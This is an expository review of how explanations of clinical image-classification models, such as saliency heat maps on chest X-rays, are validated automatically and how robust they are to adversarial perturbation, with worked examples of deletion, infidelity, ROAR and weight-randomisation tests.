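# Automated validation and adversarial robustness of explanations in clinical AI

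## What does an explanation of a clinical prediction claim, and how can it be wrong?

Explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for showing why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. In medicine, these methods usually produce heat maps laid over scans or ranked lists of the findings that raised or lowered a risk score. Most are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model that has already been trained, without changing it. Clinicians want them because nobody can tell why a diagnostic neural network gave its answer by reading its millions of parameters. Two lines of research examine whether such explanations can be trusted. Automated validation develops computational tests that score an explanation without a clinician reading it. Work on adversarial robustness examines how much an explanation can change when someone slightly alters the input, perhaps on purpose, and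 how to prevent that.

A model might give a chest radiograph a 0.87 probability of pneumonia, and the software might colour the lower part of the right lung red. The red area is a claim about the model. It means that these pixels contributed more to the 0.87 than the others did, not that pneumonia is there. This claim can be true or false regardless of whether the diagnosis is right.

The claim is also only about location, not what the model responded to there. The red would fall on the same spot whether the model responded to the white haze of an infection, a tube crossing the same area, or a texture the scanner leaves in every image. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, models that received only the lung area of each film could still use traces of where the films came from to tell COVID-19 from pneumonia, and a heat map confined to the lungs would not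 have revealed such a shortcut.

### Attribution and its methods

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, formally define an attribution. Let $F$ be a function that turns $n$ input numbers into a score between 0 and 1, let $x$ be the input, and let $x'$ be a baseline, a reference input that stands for "feature absent". An attribution is a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. When the inputs are pixels, software can draw the list as a heat map, or saliency map. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate a contribution, and each attribution method does so differently.

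The input gradient is the oldest of the methods here. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight gives its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a linear model approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels, $\partial S_c / \partial x$. The resulting gradient map shows how much the score would change for a tiny change in each pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to many copies of the image and average their gradient maps.

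A gradient can be zero even for an input that produced the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan show this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. A risk score can behave the same way once a laboratory value passes the point where further increases add no risk.

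Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

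Integrated Gradients requires someone to choose the baseline. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. But air looks black on a chest film, and the formula gives a score of zero to any pixel whose value equals its baseline. A pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) shows up as a dark area, so a black baseline would give the most informative pixels scores at or near zero. The axioms behind the method do not remove the element of choice either. Several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each does so only after fixing the class of methods and the path in advance.

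Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works inside the network instead of at the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. The method weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it ($\alpha_k^c$), adds the grids up and discards negative values:

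$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM produces its map on a grid, which measured 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. On a film 35 cm wide, each cell spans 2.5 cm, which is larger than many lung nodules. Because Grad-CAM's last step discards negative values, the map cannot show evidence against the diagnosis.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The method starts from the output score and redistributes it backward through the network one layer at a time. *What is relevant in a text document?* describes the rule that the relevance in every layer must sum to the original score. The inputs end up with scores for or against the decision.

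Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slide a grey square across the image and record how far the class probability falls at each position.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for one prediction by estimating its Shapley value, an idea from game theory. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as players who share out the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. Computing the exact shares requires switching the features on one at a time, noting what each adds, and averaging over every possible order. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, so SHAP approximates. According to *Robustness and Usefulness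 in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the approximation assumes that features are independent, but laboratory values seldom are. For example, creatinine and urea tend to rise together in kidney failure, yet a calculation that treats them as independent will run the model on patients with one very high and the other normal.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of the input (for an image, by masking patches), collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Large coefficients mark important features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses that sampling the copies at random adds uncertainty to the explanation.

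Two of these methods can disagree even when both are implemented correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective". A clinician needs to know the method and the baseline to know exactly which claim a heat map represents.

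### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it matches what a clinician would consider relevant. It is stable if it changes little when a small change to the input leaves the prediction the same. An explanation of a prediction from a chest X-ray can lack any one of these properties while having the other two.

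Radiology technicians mark left and right on a chest radiograph by placing a metal token in the corner of the field. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used films from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2% did. The tokens often differed between sites. Because pneumonia labels were so much more common at Mount Sinai, a model trained on the pooled films can do well by recognising the hospital. A hypothetical pneumonia model that works this way might receive a Mount Sinai film with a real opacity in the right lower lung.

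If the heat map highlights the token, and still does so on slightly noisier copies of the film, the map is faithful and stable but implausible. A radiologist may well conclude that the heat map is broken, even though it correctly shows a flaw in the model.

The heat map for the same model might instead highlight the opacity, and a radiologist would accept it. The map is plausible and stable, but it is false because the model took its probability from the corner of the film. When the hospital buys new tokens, the predictions will go wrong without warning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), on models that process text, suggests that an explanation both plausible and unfaithful "may be the worst-case scenario". *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for radiologists, on the grounds that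 nobody can tell such an explanation from a faithful one by inspection.

The maps in which Zech and colleagues saw the token highlighted came from a network they had trained to identify the hospital, not from their pneumonia model. Most regions of a film were also enough to identify the hospital with no token in view. A faithful map of a pneumonia model that relies on the hospital might therefore show faint color across the whole film instead of a red dot in the corner, and a reader could easily mistake that for noise.

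An explanation can be unstable even when the model has no such flaw. Suppose that a patient has an opacity in each lung, with density 0.50 on the left and 0.49 on the right, and that the model's score equals the higher density. The gradient map highlights only the left lung. If the right-hand density rises by 0.02, the score rises only to 0.51, but the map now highlights only the right lung. Each map is the correct gradient for its own film and marks real disease, but a clinician who saw both would not know how to interpret them. How bad this is depends on the method. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values barely change, from 0.255 and 0.245 to 0.25 and 0.26. Occlusion shows almost nothing in either film, because covering one opacity leaves the other visible and the score hardly changes.

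Real networks are far more complicated than this, and Smilkov and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives no reason to expect their gradients to vary smoothly. But stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because software that coloured the right lower lung red on every film, whatever the model did, would be perfectly stable.

### Attacks on the prediction and attacks on the explanation

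Small changes to an image can be accidental (scanner noise, file compression) or deliberate. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (Fayaz, Hagsong and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" for consistent explanations on similar inputs and "robustness" for explanations that hold up under disruption, including attempts to manipulate them. The practical difference is between a typical small change and the worst possible one, so an explanation may hold up under a thousand random changes and still fail under one chosen to disrupt it.

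An adversarial perturbation is a small input change $\delta$ that an attacker optimises to cause a chosen failure. The attacker limits its size, often by capping the change to any single pixel, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. *Secure Diagnostics* (Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues, 2025) sets $\epsilon = 4/255$ for X-rays of fractures, so no pixel can change by more than 4 steps on a grey scale of 255. Its search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges all the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error, then moves any pixel that has exceeded the limit back within it.

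Theirs is an attack on the prediction, and it succeeds when the model calls a broken bone healthy. An attack on the explanation has a different target. Write $A(x)$ for the heat map of image $x$ and $D$ for some measure of the distance between two maps. The attacker then looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(A(x), A(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{while} \quad F(x + \delta) \approx F(x)$$

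The patient's diagnosis stays the same, so a test of the model's accuracy will not detect the problem. A model whose predictions resist attacks can still have this problem. In the two-lung example, no small change can move the score by much, but a change of 0.02 moves the gradient map to the other side of the chest.

### What review by clinicians can establish

The obvious way to check a heat map is to show it to a radiologist. Najafi and colleagues list expert review as one of three kinds of evaluation. Domain experts judge whether explanations help with real decisions, lay people judge whether they are comprehensible, or a computer calculates a score. Expert evaluation is often preferred in clinical settings. In their own study, a specialist compared the maps by eye and then marked the clinically relevant regions on the images by hand.

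That work does not scale well. Comparing eight methods on 500 films, with three readers each and one minute per map, would take 200 hours of specialist time, and the readers would have to start again if the model were retrained. Regions that readers draw on the films can be reused, but somebody has to draw them first. Durak and colleagues value radiologists' judgement but warn that it is subjective and varies between observers. They cite a systematic review of diagnostic accuracy studies from 2016 to early 2021 in which 179 radiology studies used explanation methods and one used a formal measure of explanation quality.

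More money and more readers would fix some of this, but readers would still see only the film and the map, not the computation. If a radiologist sees the same film and the same lung-centred heat map twice, once from a model that responds to the opacity and once from the model that relies on the token, the two cases look identical. A consistent reader must therefore grade them alike, even though the map is true only of the first model. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) likewise states that user studies can assess plausibility but not faithfulness.

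An odd-looking map is still a useful warning, but the reader cannot tell from it whether the model used the wrong information or the method misdescribed a sound model. Sundararajan and colleagues found these two kinds of error hard to separate. Sometimes there is no error, as may be the case with one of their maps for a photograph of a butterfly. It also highlights the leaf the butterfly sits on, which may be context that the network legitimately used.

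Relying on approval also changes what developers build. If they keep whichever explanation method readers like best, they select for maps that look right, whether or not they are. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Durak and colleagues similarly advise against picking the map that fits clinical intuition when two methods disagree.

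If a radiologist covers the token in the corner of the film and the probability collapses, she has learned something about the model that the map could not show her. A computer can run the same check on every film overnight and turn the results into a score. These scores have limits because the model's decision process is not directly observable, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it. Covering the token, for instance, leaves a blank patch on the film, and the model may never have seen a film like that.

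## How can a computer score an explanation without a clinician?

A program can test what a heat map implies. If the map attributes most of a pneumonia score to one corner of a chest film, hiding that corner should lower the score more than hiding any other area of the same size. A program can run thousands of such tests, altering the image or the model and checking whether the result matches the map. The tests differ mainly in what the program alters, and a bad map can pass any of them.

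### Deletion and insertion

The forerunner of these tests, which Farahani, Fiok and colleagues (2022) call the classic pixel flip in *Explainable AI*, alters small regions of an image and records how the model's output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) built two scores on this idea, deletion and insertion. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, and reruns the model after each step. It then plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of the image removed, and the score is the area under this curve. If the map has found the pixels the model depends on, the probability falls early and the area is small. For the insertion score, the program starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

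Suppose that a program cuts a radiograph into four equal patches, which the heat map ranks A, B, C, D.

| Patches hidden | Probability, map's order (A first) | Probability, reverse order (D first) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each step covers a quarter of the film. Averaging the probabilities at the start and end of each step gives the area for the map's order:

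$$0.25 \times (0.70 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.375$$

The reverse order gives $0.25 \times (0.875 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.275) \approx 0.64$. The same table also gives the insertion score if both tests fill hidden patches in the same way. Adding A to an empty film leaves B, C and D hidden, so the probability is 0.45, and reading up the right-hand column gives the probabilities for the later steps. The insertion area for the map's order is therefore also about 0.64.

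The map scores better than its reverse, but this is a weak test because the reverse is only one of the 24 possible orders of four patches. A better comparison is with the average score over random orders.

Deletion measures how well the map ranks parts of the image by their effect on the model, regardless of which parts a human would consider relevant. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a car partly by the road. Highlighting the road would lower the map's score in a comparison with a box drawn around the car, but it improves the deletion score. Similarly, if a model relies on the metal token in the corner of a chest film, a map that highlights the token gets a better deletion score.

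However, the areas have no common scale. A curve that starts at 0.60 will tend to have a smaller area than one that starts at 0.90, even if the first map is worse. Image size also matters. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), one method's insertion score fell from 0.978 on small images of handwritten digits to 0.50 on large photographs, and its deletion score fell from 0.120 to 0.044. Neither change is good evidence about the method, though the first looks like a decline and the second like an improvement.

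The shape of a map also affects its score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion, because a broad map brings in secondary evidence early. A developer could therefore improve either score by sharpening or blurring the map, without learning anything more about the model. The paper treats deletion as the better metric because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a canvas far from it. But deletion ends on such a canvas, so its later steps have the same weakness.

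### Infidelity

Deletion uses only the order of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the area unchanged, even though the scores now add up to far more than the whole prediction. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that takes the sizes into account. With $F$ for the model and $A(x)$ for the map of image $x$, infidelity is

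$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I^{\top} A(x) - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ lists how much the program subtracts from each input, and $\mu$ is the distribution from which it draws $I$. The product $I^{\top} A(x)$ is the drop in the output that the map implies, and $F(x) - F(x - I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so zero is best. The program estimates it from a random sample of perturbations.

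In the four-patch example, suppose the map assigns 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 of the probability to patches A, B, C and D. The table shows how much the probability drops when the program hides each of seven combinations of patches. The map's scores imply the exact drop in four cases and are off by 0.05 in the other three, so the infidelity is about 0.001. With the same scores in reverse order, the infidelity is about 0.104.

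But suppose the program always hides the whole film. Each map's scores add up to 0.80, which is exactly the drop from 0.90 to 0.10, so both maps have an infidelity of zero and the backward one passes. Yeh and colleagues prove that, in general, if the only perturbation replaces the entire input with one fixed baseline, every explanation that satisfies completeness is optimal.

Other choices of perturbation favour other methods. Tiny changes to single features make the gradient optimal, removing one feature at a time makes occlusion optimal, and a certain way of drawing random subsets makes Shapley values optimal. The choice of $\mu$ therefore partly determines which method scores best. On images of handwritten digits with random squares removed, an explanation designed to minimise infidelity under that perturbation had an infidelity of 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP and 1.88 for Integrated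 Gradients. Yeh and colleagues say this result was to be expected.

They also tested the measure with people. They trained two models on pictures of birds and frogs with a caption alongside, one to rely on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at the maps and guessed which half of the image each model used. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimised infidelity, but did no better than chance with gradient maps (47%) or Integrated Gradients (53%). This is encouraging, but the perturbation blanked out exactly the left or right half of the image, where the experimenters had put the caption, whereas nobody knows beforehand how to divide the evidence on a real chest X-ray.

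### Maximum sensitivity

The second measure from Yeh and colleagues concerns stability. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map that any input within a distance $r$ of the original can cause:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|A(y) - A(x)\|$$

A small value is good. In the earlier example with an opacity in each lung, the gradient map changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, a distance of about 1.41, while the Shapley values change by about 0.016.

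A map that never changes has a maximum sensitivity of zero, the best possible value, whatever it shows. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the measure as a complement to infidelity. The measure also doesn't account for whether the prediction changed along with the map, and it depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score in a map halves its maximum sensitivity.

The formula measures the change at the worst nearby input, but Yeh and colleagues estimate this maximum by random sampling. The largest change in a random sample may be far below the true maximum, so a low estimate is weak evidence of adversarial robustness.

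### The objection to masked images

When a program hides a patch and the probability falls, either the patch contained evidence or the altered image is so strange that the model no longer works properly. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the second effect matters. The network in the study classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced with a constant, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was evidently still there but the original network couldn't use it.

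A deletion curve can therefore fall steeply for the wrong reason. Masking can also add false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if pixels appear in an oval region on a plain canvas, a classifier may classify the image as a balloon. They start insertion from a blurred canvas to avoid sharp edges, but they delete pixels by setting them to a constant value, because a good network can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

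Hooker and colleagues propose retraining as the remedy, in a test they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The program computes a map for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour. A new network learns the task from these altered images. The further its accuracy falls below the original network's, the better the maps were at finding useful information. The program repeats this at several removal levels and compares the drops in accuracy with those from removing random pixels.

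Some popular methods did no better than random removal across three large image collections. These were plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. The original SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, but two variants that combine the noisy maps differently did much better than random removal.

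But ROAR tests a new model instead of the one the map was meant to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows why this matters. They gave a linear model 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer, and ranked the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features in this order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. Accuracy didn't fall with retraining until they had removed all 12, which showed that the ranking was the worst possible.

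But their equation allows another reading, because one source of noise affects all 16 features. The fitted model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract noise from the other four, so removing those 12 damages the model. Although the ranking was a poor guide to which features were informative, it was much more accurate about which ones the model used.

ROAR can pass a false explanation of a radiograph model. Suppose a network relies only on the token in the corner, because the token is easy to learn, and gets 80% of films right, although the lung opacity would allow 90%. A true map highlights the token. When the token is removed, a new network learns to use the opacity and reaches 90%. If a false map highlights the opacity instead, a new network trained without the opacity learns the token and reaches only 80%. ROAR ranks the false map higher because removing the region it highlights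 leaves the new network with lower accuracy.

Redundant information is also a problem. If two regions carry the same evidence, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, so Hooker and colleagues test several removal levels and look for a sudden drop. ROAR scores also depend on how smooth the map is. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that two methods with smooth maps scored slightly higher than its own method, but blurring its own maps matched their scores.

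*Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applied ROAR to brain recordings from people with and without autism, using random removal patterns as a comparison. It removed features according to the average map for each group and emotion, so the result shows what distinguishes a group's recordings but is only weak evidence of whether the explanation for any one person was right.

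### When the blank patch looks like disease

Medical images have no neutral colour for covering a region, whereas a black square over a goldfish in a photograph at least doesn't look like a goldfish. A pneumothorax, for example, is already dark on a chest film, so hiding it with a black patch barely changes the image. The model's probability stays high, and a correct map gets a bad deletion score. If the program puts the patch over healthy lung instead, the model may misread the patch as a second pneumothorax.

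*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case in oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet. The disease can consist of missing pressure waves, so the abnormal values are low and a baseline of zeros matches them. Baselines made from blurred images or random noise avoid this exact match, but no patient's recording looks like either.

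As a remedy, Geiger and colleagues use a generated healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline. The model's disease prediction for this version should be close to neutral, and the image should look real and differ as little as possible from the original. They generate such images with two kinds of neural network. In one, the classifier guides the change towards health, and in the other, a diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class. If the healthy version differed only in the diseased pixels, Integrated Gradients would attribute the whole change in the prediction to those pixels. On three medical datasets, they report more faithful maps with these baselines than with black, blurred or noisy ones. The earlier *GANMEX* also generated its baselines, which outperformed baselines of zeros in its ROAR tests.

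The same generated image could supply the replacement pixels for a deletion test, but then errors in the generator would affect the score. Suppose the generator clears the opacity from a chest film but leaves the metal token in place. For the model that relies on the token, the pneumonia probability stays high, and Integrated Gradients assigns the token zero attribution. A developer can catch this by first checking the model's output on the baseline. Using the classifier to guide the generator lowers that output, but the generator may then produce whatever this particular classifier classifies as healthy. Geiger and colleagues included the second generator partly to rule out this circularity.

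The right replacement pixels are available in one situation, when researchers have altered an image themselves and still have the original. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, added small patches to chest X-rays and retrained a COVID-19 classifier so that it always gave patched X-rays a chosen wrong label. They then replaced the pixels that a heat map highlighted with those from the unpatched X-ray. If the heat map had highlighted the patch, this should restore the original diagnosis. With plain gradient maps, it did so for 68.4% of X-rays when the patch was a grey square of 20 by 20 pixels in the corner, but for only about 20% when the square was 60 by 60.

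This is a deletion test without the baseline problem, and it needs no radiologist. Not needing one is useful because Sun and colleagues found expert evaluation in only 8 of the 55 COVID-19 imaging applications they reviewed. But the test uses a deliberately corrupted model, and an explanation method that finds most of a small grey square may still miss a faint, diffuse infection.

### Scrambling the model

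The tests so far alter the image, but the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) alters the model. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing anything the network learned.

The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Its gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. For deep networks, Adebayo and colleagues randomise all the weights at once, one layer after another starting from the output, or a single layer while keeping the others fixed. In a companion test, they train a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, and its maps should also differ from the original network's. They measure how similar the maps are using rank correlation, the structural similarity index (SSIM, where 1 means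 identical) and a comparison of edge directions.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM proved independent of the model's weights. On a chest film, a method that works like an edge detector will trace the ribs and the border of the heart for any network, even an untrained one. The danger is that the result will look reassuringly anatomical.

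The randomisation test measures only whether a map depends on the model's weights. A program could pass it by using the weights to seed a random number generator and drawing the output as a heat map, since new weights would produce new noise. Some conclusions drawn from the test are therefore too strong. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found a low correlation between its maps before and after randomisation and took it as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the noise maps would also have a low correlation.

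A failed sanity check is open to dispute, because the outcome evidently depends on the images and the task as well as on the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that contained two objects and trained different networks to classify one or the other. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered to each network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed, as the plain gradient did. If each image contains a single object on a plain background, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight the object because there is nothing else to highlight.

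How the maps are compared matters just as much. When Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a network, the maps from Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 0.18 with the originals. When they dropped the plus and minus signs, as many heat maps do, the correlation was 0.61. The same method on the same network can therefore look sensitive or fairly insensitive to the model, depending on whether the heat map shows the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results also vary with how the new weights are drawn, and suggests that random weights may make the gradients noisier. If so, part of a low correlation may be noise.

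### What twenty retinal images can show

Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, trained a network to classify photographs of the retina as cataract, diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma or normal. To avoid judging the heat maps only by eye, they ran deletion and insertion on 20 test images, five from each class. Glaucoma scored best, with a deletion area of 0.331 and an insertion area of 0.446. They took this as a sign that the network relies on a compact region, consistent with heat maps that highlighted the optic nerve head, where glaucoma does its damage. They advised caution because the sample was small.

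The caution is well founded. If the reported spread of 0.176 in the deletion area for glaucoma is the standard deviation across the five images, a 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.11 to 0.55. That interval includes the averages for diabetic retinopathy (0.518) and normal eyes (0.507), so the ranking of the classes could easily change with another five images.

For cataract, the deletion area was 0.640 and the insertion area was 0.618. In the four-patch example, the insertion area for one order equals the deletion area for the reverse order if both use the same fill. If the same is true here, removing the least important regions first would have lowered the network's confidence slightly faster than removing the most important first. The map's ranking did no better than a random ranking would on average.

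The cataract result is stranger because the network in the same study never gave any class in the test set a probability above 0.716. If the deletion curves started no higher than that, an average height of 0.640 means that the network's confidence averaged about nine-tenths of its starting value throughout the deletion. Perhaps cataract clouds the entire photograph, so no single region matters much, in which case the method may be sound. Or perhaps a retina with large parts masked out looks like cataract, which lowers contrast and sharpness throughout the image, in which case the test is invalid. Five images are too few to tell which explanation is right, but running the network on a fully masked photograph would help.

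The small sample was avoidable, too. The study's test set had 633 images, and the network took 64.8 milliseconds per image on an ordinary graphics card. Running both tests on all 633 images, with 100 steps per curve, would have taken about 2.3 hours, not counting the time to make the maps. Adding curves for random orderings would have doubled that time and shown whether any of the four classes beat chance.

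### Software and running costs

Software packages for running these tests already exist. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, survey several, including Quantus, which evaluates explanations of image classifiers, and two benchmarks, OpenXAI and M4. They group the measures into six families, among them faithfulness, robustness and randomisation. The weaknesses they list are that M4 covers faithfulness but not robustness, OpenXAI relies on synthetic data, and Quantus has trouble aligning explanations with human judgement.

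A larger worry is that the scores depend on settings that few researchers tune or justify. The baseline, the order of removal, the scaling of the maps and the measure of similarity can all change the outcome. A developer can make a method look better without improving it by trying several combinations and reporting the most favorable, so comparisons are more reliable if developers fix the settings in advance. Different scores can also favor different methods.

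Deletion and insertion take little computing time. Testing eight methods on 500 films, with 100 steps per map, requires 400,000 runs of the model. This takes about seven hours at the speed of the retinal network, compared with 200 hours of specialist time for the same maps. Maximum sensitivity can take far longer, because it needs a new map for every nearby image. If an occlusion map takes 200 runs, then maps for 50 nearby images take 10,000, or about 11 minutes for one film. The basic randomisation test needs only new maps, but the version with shuffled labels requires training another network.

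ROAR requires by far the most computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 method variants at five removal levels on three image collections and trained five networks for each combination, for a total of 1,350 trainings. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods, five levels and three repetitions. That still meant 120 trainings, too many for the large photographs of ImageNet, so it ran the test on a collection of much smaller images. If a hospital's model takes five hours to train, 120 trainings would occupy one graphics card for 25 days.

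## Do explanations point to the right place when the answer is known?

Deletion, infidelity and the randomisation test do not require knowing which part of an image carries the signal. When researchers do know, they can check a heat map directly against this ground truth. Radiologists can provide it by outlining the disease on real films, or researchers can create a prediction task whose signal lies in one known region. Outlining is natural for clinicians, but the outlines show where the disease is, which may not be what the model used.

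### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

A program can measure how well a map agrees with an outline in several ways. For intersection over union (IoU), it keeps only the pixels above some cut-off and compares the two areas:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the map and the outline}}{\text{area in either}}$$

If the outline covers 100 pixels, the map covers 300, and they share 60, the IoU is 60/340, or about 0.18. The hit rate is more lenient, since a map counts as a hit whenever its hottest pixel falls inside the outline.

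The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) needs no fixed cut-off. The program lowers the cut-off step by step and plots precision (the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline) against recall (the share of the outline that the map highlights). A perfect map scores 1, and a random map scores roughly the fraction of the film that the outline fills. A score of 0.2 is therefore respectable for a tiny lesion but no better than chance if the lesion fills a fifth of the film.

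*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used AUPRC to test eight methods on two public collections of chest radiographs. One had 10,675 films, with outlines of each pneumothorax, and the other had 14,863 films, with boxes around pneumonia. The methods included plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and its smoothed version, Grad-CAM, and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but highlights whole regions instead of single pixels.

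| | AUPRC, pneumothorax | AUPRC, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the mean of all the outlines in the training and validation films, so it is the same for every patient. It contains no information about the individual film or the model, yet on pneumonia it scored higher than seven of the eight methods. A map can therefore get a fair score just by marking the part of the chest where pneumonia usually occurs.

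The gap in the last row is weak evidence about whether the heat maps describe the classifiers correctly. The localisation networks learned from the outlines themselves, while the classifiers behind the heat maps learned only from yes-or-no labels. The gap is still a good reason to train a localisation network if a hospital wants locations, as Arun and colleagues recommend.

More worryingly, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients located the boxes on the pneumonia films better when the network had random weights than when it was trained. For Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, training made no significant difference. A random network has learned nothing about pneumonia, so the accuracy of its maps must have come from the film itself.

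Arun and colleagues set three further criteria. The map had to change when they randomised the weights, and it had to agree with maps from a second network of the same design and from one of a different design. No method met all four criteria. XRAI, the best at finding disease, failed the randomisation test on both collections. Its maps were the most consistent, with an SSIM of 0.836 between two training runs on pneumonia, compared with 0.270 for SmoothGrad. But two networks trained from different random starts may rely on different evidence, in which case correct maps should differ. Arun and colleagues concede that the maps need not agree.

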